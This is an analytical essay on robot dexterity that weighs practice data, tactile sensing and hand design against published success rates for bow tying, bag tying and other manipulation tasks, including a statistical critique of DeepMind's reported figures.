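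Recap trains the policy on both good and bad movements, each labeled as such. When the robot does the job, the software gives the policy the "good" label to prompt good movements. The training data includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over when it was starting to go wrong. The corrections are particularly useful because they start from the mistakes this robot makes.

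Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

Most of the gain in completions per hour must have come from speed, unless the robot had been failing very often. If a robot starts at 80 per cent success and halves its failures, it reaches 90 per cent, which adds only an eighth to its output. To double its output, it would also have to work nearly 80 per cent faster. Copying the operators can't easily produce that speed, since they never demonstrated the task that fast.

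Ribbon suits this sort of practice in one respect, because a robot can untie a failed bow and reuse the ribbon until it becomes too creased. If tying and untying a bow took 90 seconds in total, ten robots could make 5,133 attempts in about 13 hours. But people would have to step in when the ribbon tangled, because a robot left alone could keep pulling the tangle tighter for hours.

Scoring is harder, because a score based on two even loops and a tight centre would rate a granny bow as highly as a reef bow. Practice would then make the robot quicker and more consistent at tying the wrong knot. A better test would pull on the loops or jolt the box and measure how well the bow holds, but each attempt would take longer.

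For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, a version of its general-purpose AI model, to build virtual practice spaces from a single camera view and to review failed attempts. Engineers then don't have to model every table and box by hand, and the robot can practise in a copy of the place where it will work. But a single view of a gift box doesn't show the ribbon underneath it, and no ordinary picture shows how slippery the ribbon is, so these spaces are likely to help more with finding and reaching for objects than with tightening a knot.

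Reviewing failures could be more valuable for bow tying. A reviewer can rewind the video to before the fingers covered a crossing, and could then see that a reversed wrap caused a granny bow. It is unconfirmed how much the virtual spaces or the reviews contributed to the ribbon bow in November.

Virtual practice also brings this view closer to the view that robots need better models. Training in simulation still depends on a person or a neural network modelling the ribbon well enough, even though the policy doesn't need that model when it ties a real bow.

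### Why people need fewer attempts

One objection to this view is that people don't need 5,133 demonstrations to learn to tie a shoe. An adult who can tie one kind of bow can often learn another after watching it a few times. Kanishka Rao, Google DeepMind's director of robotics, acknowledged in July 2026 that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity*. Critics argue that if robots need thousands of times as many examples as people, they must lack something besides data.

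Supporters reply that the comparison starts too late in a person's life. A five-year-old who learns to tie a shoe has already spent years pulling on string, blankets and sleeves. The fair comparison is with a robot that has had broad training. Google DeepMind needed no more than 100 demonstrations to teach such a robot most of the short tasks it tried. But those tasks were parts of longer jobs. Packing the whole lunch bag and folding the whole paper fox still took thousands of demonstrations each, even after the broad training.

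The child's head start is also smaller than it sounds. At 12 waking hours a day, five years come to about 22,000 hours, and a child spends only part of that time handling things. DeepMind had collected thousands of hours of robot demonstrations by March 2025. The robots may still have had less experience, but the difference is hardly large enough to explain why a child can learn from one or two mistakes and a robot can't. A child's experience is also more varied, and the child chooses what to try next, while most of the robots' hours came from operators carrying out assigned tasks.

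Another reply is that learning from few examples matters less for machines. Each child has to learn to tie shoes separately, but a company can copy one trained network to every robot of the same type. Spread over a thousand robots, 5,133 demonstrations come to about five per robot. This is a good argument for a factory robot that ties the same ribbon on the same box all year. It's weaker for a household robot that has to learn to tie a new kind of ribbon within a few tries, because nobody will have recorded thousands of examples with that ribbon.

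Practice is a partial answer, since a robot that learns from its own failures doesn't need a person to demonstrate every correction. But Recap retrains the policy only after collecting many attempts, whereas the people Rao described notice that the ribbon is more slippery than usual and pull harder on the next attempt. A policy could learn to adapt this way if it practised with many ribbons and could remember its recent attempts, but the shoelace policy had no such memory.

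There is also a limit to what a robot can learn from more recordings of the same kind. The policy in *ALOHA Unleashed* received no measurement of the tension in the lace. A child feels the half knot go slack and pulls again, but the robot can respond only once the slack is visible.

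## The view that robots need better hands and a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks (2025) argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that more recordings won't make robots dexterous, because the recordings leave out touch. Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992 and later founded a company that sold thousands of robots, many of them to factories.

Brooks doubts that a network can learn dexterity just by taking in more data. He argues that machine learning has succeeded with signals that people had long known how to record, store and play back to somebody else, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. Before speech recognition software learns from sound, engineers usually cut the sound into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed when they worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Networks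 that label pictures receive pixels already arranged in a grid, and language models receive text already split into word fragments.

Brooks singled out Figure and Tesla, two American companies that planned to train humanoids on videos of people doing chores. A video of someone tying a ribbon shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation is only slightly better in his view, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. He quoted his colleague Benjie Holson's estimate that robots trained this way are precise to between one and three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, but the gap under a crossed ribbon is only a few millimetres wide. But the estimate can't hold for every such robot, since DeepMind's ALOHA robot had already tied shoelaces in 2024.

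Brooks also thinks engineers are teaching robots the wrong kind of rule, a policy that goes straight from what the robot senses to its next movement. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. For example, someone tying a bow knows the wrap comes next and presses harder if the loop starts to slide.

He has a commercial interest in the question because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon do the work. His claim about human hands, however, is based on decades of experiments by other people.

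### What people lose with numb fingertips

In 1984 the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling measured how hard people squeezed a small object when lifting it between finger and thumb. The object's surface was sandpaper, suede or silk. People squeezed harder when the surface was more slippery, but used only a little more force than they needed to keep the object from slipping.

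When a robot pulls on a ribbon, as with a pastry in tongs, each fingertip has to press with at least the load divided by twice the coefficient of friction. For a pull of 2 newtons, that is 2.5 newtons if the coefficient is 0.4 and 5 newtons if it is 0.2. A robot that can't sense friction has to either grip every ribbon as tightly as slippery satin requires, which may crease it, or accept that some ribbons will slide out.

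Johansson and Westling found that people no longer matched their grip to the surface when their fingertips were numbed with a local anaesthetic. They also found that people tighten their grip less than a tenth of a second after a small slip. A ribbon sliding at five centimetres per second moves less than five millimetres in that time. ALOHA's shoelace policy processed camera images once a second, so the ribbon could have slid five centimetres between updates.

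Brooks describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This took her seven seconds with normal fingertips and four times as long when they were numb. With numb fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and had trouble turning the match she finally grasped, even though she could still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles.

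She did light the match, however. Two videos of one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that a hand without fingertip touch can still do delicate work, though slowly and with many failed attempts. A robot that retries often enough may therefore produce a good video without any sense of touch.

According to the research that Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four kinds of receptor differ in whether they respond to steady pressure or only to changes, and in how large an area of skin they cover. One kind, the Meissner corpuscle, picks up the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

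### How a robot fingertip senses touch

Tactile sensing means measuring contact, pressure or slip at the robot's fingers. One method is to put a small camera inside the fingertip, behind a soft skin. When the finger presses on something, the camera photographs the skin bulging inwards. Marks on the inside of the skin show how far it stretches sideways.

To catch a slipping ribbon, a robot needs to detect sideways stretch in its skin. As the pull on the ribbon rises, the ribbon drags the skin with it. The edges of the contact usually slip first because the pressure is lowest there, and the skin springs back at those points while the middle still holds. A robot that detects this can tighten its grip before the ribbon slips out.

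In a pressure array, rows of wire run along one side of a material and columns of wire along the other. The material's electrical resistance falls when something presses on it, and a small computer measures the resistance at each crossing in turn. The sensor described in Haptica Sensorics' *Performance Specifications* does this 120 times a second, with crossings as close as five millimetres apart. At that spacing, a fingertip 15 millimetres wide has room for about nine measuring points.

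Such an array could show that the finger holds the ribbon off-centre, but it is poor at detecting a slip. Ribbon has the same width and thickness along its length, so the pressure pattern hardly changes as the ribbon slides through the fingers. It changes clearly only when the end of the ribbon passes, which is too late.

Magnetic sensors can also detect sideways forces. EDI, a Latvian research institute, describes a robot hand with small magnets in its soft fingertips. Sensors at 17 points measure how the magnetic field shifts in three directions, 1,000 times a second, and software can use those readings to estimate the pressing and sideways forces at each point. The tested range starts at 0.15 newtons, about the weight of a 15-gram object.

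The cheapest method needs no sensor in the fingertip at all. An electric motor's turning force is proportional to its current, so the fingertip force is roughly

*F* = η*GKI* / ℓ,

where *I* is the current, *K* is the motor's turning force per ampere, *G* is the gear ratio, ℓ is the distance from the joint to the fingertip and η is the share of the force that gets through the gears. The weak point is η, which changes with temperature, wear and the direction of movement. If friction in the gears is equivalent to half a newton at the fingertip, a ribbon's tug of 0.2 newtons may not show up. Motor current is therefore better for judging whether the robot is pulling a knot hard than for noticing that a loop has begun to slide.

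It is harder to feel whether the fingers are holding one layer of a plastic bag or two. A second layer adds perhaps 0.025 millimetres, which a soft fingertip probably absorbs without any visible change. The robot would have to rub the film between finger and thumb, as people do. When the two move in opposite directions, a single layer must slip against at least one of them, but two layers can slide over each other while each sticks to its own fingertip. A fingertip that senses sideways stretch could distinguish these cases, unless static makes the layers cling together. A pressure array would register almost the same squeeze in both.

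These camera-based fingertips also weaken Brooks's comparison with speech and pictures, because they turn touch into an image and engineers already have good ways of feeding images to a network. His complaint about data still holds, since the internet has billions of ordinary photographs but very few pictures taken from inside a fingertip.

### The SharpaWave hand

The hand that tied knots for DeepMind in July has sensors of this kind. RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025), the manufacturer's own announcement, lists a miniature camera and more than 1,000 tactile pixels in each fingertip. The sensors measure push in three directions and twist about three axes. The stated precision is 0.005 newtons, the weight of half a gram. A 20-centimetre piece of ribbon weighs about that much if it is 25 millimetres wide and weighs 100 grams per square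 metre.

A motor drives each of the SharpaWave hand's 22 joints. Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists a fingertip force of over 20 newtons, far more than tying a bow takes, and a price of 50,000 dollars. Robotic Gizmos, a gadget blog, reports that the hand can close and open four times a second.

The 1,000 tactile pixels roughly match the number of receptors in a human fingertip, but the two are hard to compare. Human receptors respond to several different things, and the hand has about 12,000 more of them in the palm and the rest of the fingers. Still, Brooks wrote in September 2025 that robots would need touch sensing at a level nobody had yet built in a laboratory, and three months later Sharpa announced mass production of a hand whose fingertip sensors, by their specifications, come fairly close to that level.

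Gemini Robotics 2.5 benefits from these sensors only if it receives their signals, and no source cited here confirms that it does. DeepMind describes the model as turning vision and language into movement. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for a smaller related model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, lists its inputs as text, images and numbers describing the robot's joints. Sharpa has promoted its part in the July demonstrations, but Gasgoo's *Google Releases Next-Generation Robotics Foundation Model, Paired with Sharpa Dexterous Hand* (2026) describes only what the hand can sense, not whether the model used those signals.

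The model could still receive some information about touch. The fingertip sensors contain cameras, so engineers could in principle give their pictures to the model as extra images. Joint angles also provide some information about force. Suppose a finger's motor pushes with one newton for every degree between the finger and its target. If the ribbon stops the finger three degrees short, the finger is pressing with about three newtons, and a network that receives both the target and the actual angle can learn to estimate this force.

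The November bow is therefore not yet evidence for or against Brooks's view. If the robot tied it using cameras alone, the bow is evidence that touch matters less than he thinks. If the model also used the fingertip sensors, the bow is evidence that he was right about touch but too pessimistic about how long it would take to add.

### VLAs with and without touch

Several recent experiments compare the same robot with and without touch. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) comes closest to the problem of a hidden ribbon. In its experiment, a robot had to take an object out of an opaque bag. It succeeded in 81.7 per cent of attempts with touch and no wrist camera, and in 50 per cent with a wrist camera and no touch. Both versions also had cameras that viewed the scene from outside and from the robot's own viewpoint.

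The robot also had to pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard. Here the researchers tried all four combinations, with 60 attempts each.

| Wiping a whiteboard | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Without wrist camera | 13 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| With wrist camera | 28 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

Touch helped far more when the robot had no wrist camera. With the camera, touch made the robot more likely to pick up the eraser, but once it held the eraser, it finished the task about 90 per cent of the time with or without touch. The camera and the fingertip sensors seem to supply much of the same information when the contact is in the camera's view. This is a reason to expect touch to help most in the tuck and the second loop of a bow, where the fingers block every camera.

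The results for plugging in a connector were less conclusive. The robot scored 46.7 per cent with touch but no wrist camera and 33.3 per cent with the camera but no touch, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*VLA-Touch* (2025) found gains in an earlier and smaller test. Its robot used touch first to choose what to do, for example by telling a full cup from an empty one or picking the smoother of two sponges, and then to control its movements. When the robot no longer used touch to control its movements, its successes fell from 9 to 6 with cups, from 12 to 5 in wiping and from 7 to 4 in peeling, out of 20 attempts at each. The drop with cups alone could easily be luck. The fall in the total, from 28 to 15 out of 60, is harder to put down to chance, but even the better version failed more than half the time.

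The level of detail in the tactile data also matters. On four tasks, including inserting a tube and placing a bottle, the policy in *SimpleTouch* (2026) succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts without touch. Adding a single summary of each tactile image raised this to 57.5 per cent, and adding the full set of 197 pieces, which preserve where on the fingertip the contact was, raised it to 74.3 per cent. The network that interpreted the tactile images had been trained beforehand. Training it further on the four tasks lowered the success rate slightly, to 70.5 per cent, possibly because the small amount of new data degraded its earlier training.

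*GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports the largest gap between results with and without touch. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, controlled a robot that pushed a tube into a hole. It succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts with touch and 31 per cent without. When the tube jammed, the robot without touch kept pushing in nearly the same direction, while the robot with touch tried other angles and positions until the tube went in. Pushing a fold of ribbon through a hole also requires trying different angles and positions, but a ribbon can buckle without resisting as clearly as a jammed tube does.

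Adding sensors doesn't always improve a robot. The plain VLA in *AT-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts at four tasks. Feeding tactile signals directly into the model throughout each task lowered its success by 9 per cent, probably because a VLA has learned nearly everything from cameras and constant, unfamiliar signals disrupt what it has learned, especially while the hand is moving through empty air. The researchers then added a gate that controls when touch can influence the movements, and the model did 17 per cent better than the plain version. Updating the touch input more often than the camera input added another 11 per cent.

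These experiments can also overstate the benefit of touch. A large drop in success when touch is removed may mean only that one policy has come to depend on it, and the task might still be possible by sight. In *TacInno* (2026), removing touch from the model cut average success by 57.5 percentage points. A second test replaced the tactile signal in trained policies with a fixed picture of a finger touching nothing. The paper's own policy reached a can but failed to lift it, while FTP-1, another policy with tactile sensors, still lifted the can. A robot fitted with tactile sensors may therefore not be using them.

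Together, the experiments are good evidence that touch raises success rates where contact is hard to see. They don't show how much it would help with ribbon, because the objects were mostly rigid and no source cited here compares the same robot tying a bow with and without touch.

### Surgeons who can't feel the thread

The best counterexample to Brooks is surgery with the da Vinci robot. For more than twenty years, surgeons used it to stitch wounds and tie knots in fine thread with little or no force feedback. They sat at a console, watched a magnified three-dimensional picture, and moved instruments that ended in two small jaws. Surgeons had performed millions of operations this way before the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, added force-feedback instruments to its da Vinci 5 in 2024.

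A surgeon at the console can see much of what the fingers would otherwise feel. The thread straightens as it tightens, and the tissue puckers where the stitch pulls on it. Tension is harder to see in the ribbon on a gift box, because cardboard doesn't pucker and a flat ribbon looks much the same whether it is pulled lightly or hard. The surgeon also has a lifetime of handling objects and years of tying knots by hand, so a small movement in the picture is enough to suggest how hard the thread is pulling.

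In *Effects of visual force feedback on robot-assisted surgical task performance*, Reiley, Akinbiyi and colleagues (2008) tested how much that experience matters by showing surgeons the force on the thread as they tied knots through a da Vinci. With the display, surgeons new to the robot broke fewer threads and pulled more consistently. Those who knew the robot well gained nothing measurable, apparently because practice had taught them to judge force by eye.

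This gives some support to the data view, because if people can learn to see tension, a network with enough examples might too. The operators who recorded thousands of bows for ALOHA couldn't feel the lace through the robot either, but they still tied it, so the camera images must have held enough information for a person to tie it. A policy trained on those recordings then tied laces with two-finger grippers and cameras alone.

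But the operators, like the surgeons, had knowledge that the cameras didn't record. They knew from years of tying their own shoes that a half knot needs a firm pull, while the robot had to work out from the movements alone when a pull was firm enough. The recorded tasks are also a biased sample, because companies keep the ones that people can do through a robot with no sense of touch and drop the rest. Success with teleoperated shoelace tying is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for thin film or slippery ribbon.

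So live touch isn't necessary for every knot, and Brooks's claim that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" is too strong for shoelaces. But the claim may be right about reliability, because the woman with numb fingertips, the inexperienced surgeons and the tactile experiments all suggest that failures and fumbling are more common without touch.

### When more fingers help

Surgeons can also tie knots with instruments instead of fingers. A surgeon can wrap the thread around a closed instrument, reach through the wrap to grasp the loose end, and pull it back through. This avoids one of the hardest steps in tying a bow, which is pushing the loop through the hole. A robot with slim gripper tips could pull a fold of ribbon through in the same way, and the tips would fit into gaps too small for a human-sized finger.

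More fingers help when a robot has to hold one thing and move another with the same hand. Yamakawa, Namiki and colleagues (2007) showed this in *One-handed knotting of a flexible rope with a high-speed multifingered robot hand having tactile sensors*. Their robot tied a knot with one hand by forming a loop, swapping the positions of two stretches of rope between its fingers, and pulling the end through. The swap was the difficult part because the fingers had to let the rope roll without dropping it. The researchers analysed how the rope moved during the swap and used the tactile sensors to control the grip.

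The robot therefore had a model of the movement, a capable hand and a sense of touch, which were all the proposed remedies except large amounts of data. But its method suited one knot in one kind of rope, and a bow needs a second half knot, tied with folded loops while the first stays tight.

A second gripper can often replace the extra fingers, but not when a task needs a third point of contact. In bow tying, for example, something has to hold the half knot down while both grippers form loops, and a spare finger could do that. Fingers also let a hand roll film between finger and thumb, or press a pipette's plunger while holding its handle.

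Every extra joint adds its own error. If a finger has joints 80, 45 and 25 millimetres from its tip, and each is off by one degree in the same direction, the fingertip is about 2.6 millimetres out of place. That may be most of the width of the hole in a half-tied bow. A gripper's fingers share a single joint, though errors in the arm affect both designs. A five-fingered hand also covers more of the ribbon, and an idle finger can snag a loop.

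Hands are also harder to train. Holson, quoted by Brooks, observed that operators struggle to do more with robot fingers than open and close them. Most of the recorded training data for a 22-joint hand may therefore show it moving only as a gripper would. DeepMind's July results were generally better for grippers than for hands, although the two did different tasks.

Factories have mostly chosen parallel grippers over jointed hands. Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel gripper, and that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Sharpa in effect disputes this, because it designed its hand for more than a million gripping cycles, according to heise online. If a bow takes 20 grips and 90 seconds, a million cycles would be enough for 50,000 bows, or about 52 days of continuous tying.

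That durability is acceptable for a laboratory but poor for a packing line, where replacing a worn pair of hands would cost $100,000 at the listed price. Scientific American reports Brooks's forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, but also quotes Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem". The work of Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in 2026 suggests that ten years is too long an estimate. However, no source cited here reports whether the robots earned back their cost, and handling metal brackets requires much less of a robot's fingertips than handling ribbon.

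## How reliably the robots do it

No source cited here gives a success rate for the bow that Gemini Robotics 2.5 tied in November. The closest figures are the success rates Google DeepMind published in July 2026 for eleven tasks attempted by Gemini Robotics 2, two of them with plastic bags. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists all eleven.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
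| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
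| Franka Duo with Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo with Robotiq gripper | Packing sets of tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo with Robotiq gripper | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

One trained network controlled all three set-ups. The rates match those Humanoid.guide took from DeepMind's charts. In its chart caption, DeepMind called the whole-body and gripper results medium to high and wrote that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging".

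Google DeepMind made bolder claims in its advertising than in its caption. Its product page for that version, *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists screwing in a light bulb and tying knots as examples of delicate actions the model makes possible. The robot failed to screw in the bulb in almost two-thirds of attempts. It also failed more than half the time at tying trash bags, if those are the knots the page refers to.

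### Soft bags and rigid bulbs

Softness does not seem to have been the main obstacle for the SharpaWave hands, because the robot did better with bags than with rigid objects. It succeeded in 44 and 40 per cent of attempts with the two kinds of bag, compared with 36 per cent when installing a bulb and 32 per cent with the dustpan.

Unscrewing the bulb was the exception, probably because it requires less precise alignment. A bulb already in its socket can only turn or come out, so the hand can grip it a little crookedly and still succeed. To install one, the robot has to line it up with the socket, press lightly and turn. If the bulb tilts by a few degrees, the thread catches at an angle and jams. Utomo similarly attributed the difference to the need to hold an alignment while applying a turning force.

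Pushing a fold of ribbon through a half-tied bow also needs careful alignment at a spot that the fingers partly cover. So part of the robot's difficulty with bows may not come from the ribbon's softness. However, two tasks with rigid objects are too few to prove this, and DeepMind may have chosen them because they were difficult.

### What 25 attempts can show

All five SharpaWave success rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests 25 attempts at each task, though no source cited here confirms this. The trash bag's 44 per cent would then be 11 successes, and the ziplock bag's 40 per cent would be 10. Fifty attempts at each task would also fit, but only if all five tasks happened to have an even number of successes, which has a chance of about 1 in 32.

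With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. Statisticians express this with a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, one common version runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For 10 successes in 25 attempts, the interval is about 23 to 59 per cent. The robot might therefore close a ziplock bag fewer than one time in four, or more than half the time.

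The same formula gives 27 to 63 per cent for the trash bag and 17 to 52 per cent for the dustpan. These ranges overlap so much that ranking the four harder tasks makes little sense. The interval for unscrewing the bulb is 75 to 98 per cent, well above the others, so the difference between that task and the harder four is real.

The other six rates can't come from 25 attempts. If the 89.6 per cent for precise insertion is a simple share of successes, it would require at least 48 attempts, with 43 successes. The rate for picking and placing would require at least 31. Those rates may instead be averages over several different objects.

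A confidence interval on a success rate accounts only for chance variation between trials. It doesn't account for testers always starting the ribbon in the same place or counting a loosely closed bag as closed.

A video of one good bow is also weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds 40 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one good take in five. A viewer quoted by Utomo asked for long, continuous shots instead of five-second clips, with good reason. A video of twenty bows in a row, including the failures, would be much better evidence of how reliably the robot ties them.

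### Is it the hand or the task?

The gripper's three success rates average 81 per cent, and the SharpaWave hands' five average 49 per cent. Utomo concluded that more degrees of freedom had led to worse results on fine work. The figures can't support that conclusion, because the gripper wasn't tested on tying a trash bag and the SharpaWave hands weren't tested on the insertion tasks.

The hands and the gripper were also on different robots, the hands on a humanoid that has to control its whole body and the gripper on a pair of arms made for tabletop work. An error of a few millimetres at the humanoid's shoulder or waist would affect its results whatever hand it had.

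Differences between tasks can be this large. With the same SharpaWave hands, the robot's results ranged from 32 to 92 per cent, a wider spread than the gap between the two averages. With the Inspire hands, moving the object from a shelf to the floor cut success by about 30 percentage points. ZERITH V2.5 did far worse at fitting a bag into a bin than at picking up and placing objects.

The most similar tasks in DeepMind's results are picking objects up from a table with the Inspire hands and picking and placing them with the gripper. The hands scored 68.4 per cent and the gripper 74.2, a gap of only about six points. Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hand from that of the robot it is attached to.

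To isolate the effect of the hand, DeepMind would have to mount both hands on the same arm, train the model on a similar number of demonstrations with each, and have both tie the same trash bags from the same starting positions. It would need about 150 attempts with each hand to reliably detect a true difference between 44 and 60 per cent.

### The November evaluation

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. According to a Spanish-language blog post about Parada's announcement by the hosting company Donweb, success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent compared with earlier versions, and task completion rose by 20 to 30 per cent. No source cited here defines these two measures or gives a rate for the bow, the pipette or the bag.

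"Success rate" and "task completion" may well differ. A robot that forms both loops of a bow but fails to tighten them has done most of the job without succeeding. In Physical Intelligence's household challenges, average progress was 20 points higher than the average success rate.

The size of the improvement is also unclear. A rise of 100 per cent most likely means that the success rate doubled, since a rise of 100 percentage points would take a task from never succeeding to always succeeding. Doubling could take a robot from 10 per cent to 20, which would still be too unreliable to be useful, or from 45 per cent to a useful 90.

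Applied to the July results, the reported range would give these rates:

| Task | July rate | After a 30% rise | After a 100% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a trash bag | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% | 42% | 64% |

These are illustrations, because DeepMind may not have repeated the July tasks. The range can't apply to every task, because one that already succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time can't improve by 30 per cent without passing 100. Unscrewing bulbs, precise insertion and packing tools were all above that level. The range probably describes groups of tasks, or tasks on which the earlier models were weak. The "earlier versions" may also include models older than Gemini Robotics 2, which would make the gain since July smaller.

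A small test could easily miss an improvement at the low end of the range. If the trash-bag rate rose from 44 to about 57 per cent, the robot would on average tie about 14 bags in 25 attempts instead of 11. But a robot that hadn't improved would tie 14 or more in about one in six such tests.

Testing over 200 tasks helps in estimating the average success rate. Ten attempts at each would make 2,000 in total, enough to estimate the average for those tasks to within about two percentage points. The rate for each task would still be very uncertain. Five successful bows in ten attempts, for example, would be consistent with any true rate from 24 to 76 per cent. A broad evaluation can therefore be good evidence that the model improved without showing much about how dependably it ties a bow.

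The write-up also reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent around obstacles and 43 per cent near people, again without giving the starting rates.

### "Human-level dexterity"

In July, Parada wrote that DeepMind was still working on precision and speed "to achieve human-level dexterity". Kanishka Rao, the company's director of robotics, told reporters that true dexterity remained a distant goal, according to The Star. He said the robots moved slowly because they had to pause over decisions that people make without thinking. *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, in The Next Web, used DeepMind's own figures to conclude that the robots were slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

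A little over three months later, the product page accompanying Parada's November announcement said that Gemini Robotics 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity" with both 22-degree-of-freedom hands and grippers. The Donweb write-up more cautiously calls the new skills a step towards dexterity comparable to a person's.

The published figures don't support the slogan on the product page. An adult can tie a trash bag almost every time, in a few seconds. Even if the new model doubled the July rate, it would fail about one time in eight. DeepMind may have made much larger gains on that task, but then it could easily publish the rate, which would be a better advertisement than the slogan. The slogan may also refer to the range of movements the model can make with the hand, in which case it could be true even if the robot still drops the bag.

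### Ninety-six per cent in a factory

Google reported a 96 per cent success rate from a trial at Mercedes-Benz, the only absolute success rate for Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the sources cited here. EconoTimes describes the trial as a proof of concept, and Donweb notes that it has no public protocol. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be 80 to 99 per cent if the robots handled 25 brackets, and about 95 to 97 per cent if they handled 1,000. A trial on running production lines probably involved far more than 25 brackets, so chance is unlikely to be the main source of uncertainty.

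With a 4 per cent failure rate, the robot fails once in every 25 picks on average and has less than a 2 per cent chance of completing 100 picks without a mistake. At one bracket a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argued that factory work is harder for robots than it looks when compared with laundry, because errors disrupt more. A robot that misses the corner of a shirt tries again and loses a second, but if it drops a bracket on a car production line, the station stops and the line behind it backs up. In his view, factories care less about how many skills a robot has than about whether it can repeat one of them thousands of times without an error that requires a person to step in.

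Showing high reliability takes a long test. If a robot makes no mistakes in *n* attempts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A company that wants to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

The harm a mistake does depends more on the task than on the building, though O'Shei's contrast between factory and home is useful. The Mercedes-Benz robots were filling trays, and a tray with a missing bracket may do no harm if someone notices before it reaches the line. A failed bow wastes a minute and may crease the ribbon. Mistakes in laboratory pipetting can be far more serious. Many experiments use plates with 96 wells, and a robot that got each transfer right 96 per cent of the time would fill a whole plate correctly only about once in 50 tries. People might not notice which wells were wrong.

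Retries could close much of the gap if the robot can detect its failures. In July, DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, was right 82.4 per cent of the time when judging from video whether a task had succeeded, according to Utomo. With the same accuracy on brackets, the robot would detect about three of its four failures in every 100 picks and could correct nearly all of those three, raising its success rate to about 99 per cent.

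But the same detector would also misjudge some of the successful picks. If it got 17.6 per cent of them wrong, it would raise about 17 false alarms for every three real failures it caught, and the robot would spend most of its correction time on brackets that were already in place. A factory could avoid this by weighing each tray or photographing it from above. There is no such simple check for a bow, especially when a reef bow has to be told from a granny bow.

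ER 2 was weaker at judging how far a task had progressed. In DeepMind's test, it placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 46.2 per cent for the best general-purpose model in the comparison. A robot tying a bow could make this kind of mistake and start the first loop before the half knot is tight.

The 96 per cent may already include retries, but this is unconfirmed. If a robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again counts as successful, Google's figure is closer to what a factory needs to know, but there is less room for retries to improve it.

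### Towels, laces and bags from other developers

Few of DeepMind's competitors publish enough to allow a comparison. In August 2026, Utomo looked for success rates on individual tasks from four other robot developers. Figure, Tesla and the Chinese company Unitree had published none, though Figure had released videos. Physical Intelligence had published results for its latest model, but only relative to a specialised system. Utomo, who writes for a company that sells AI customer-service software, warned that if critics punish DeepMind for its low figures, the next laboratory will publish only videos.

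The best result for a soft object is still Gobano's 99.5 per cent success rate at folding towels, though its robot was slower than a person. If it folded one towel a minute, it would have failed about five times in its 18-hour shift. At a 96 per cent success rate, it would have failed about 43 times.

Gobano's robot performed only one task, which probably explains much of its lead over DeepMind's general-purpose model. The same trade-off between versatility and reliability appears with laces. The network that tied shoelaces in *ALOHA Unleashed* did nothing else, and it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with neatly laid laces. DeepMind's July network, which could also walk, pack tools and unscrew bulbs, tied trash bags in 44 per cent of attempts. Shoelaces and trash bags are too different for these figures to show which system is more dexterous.

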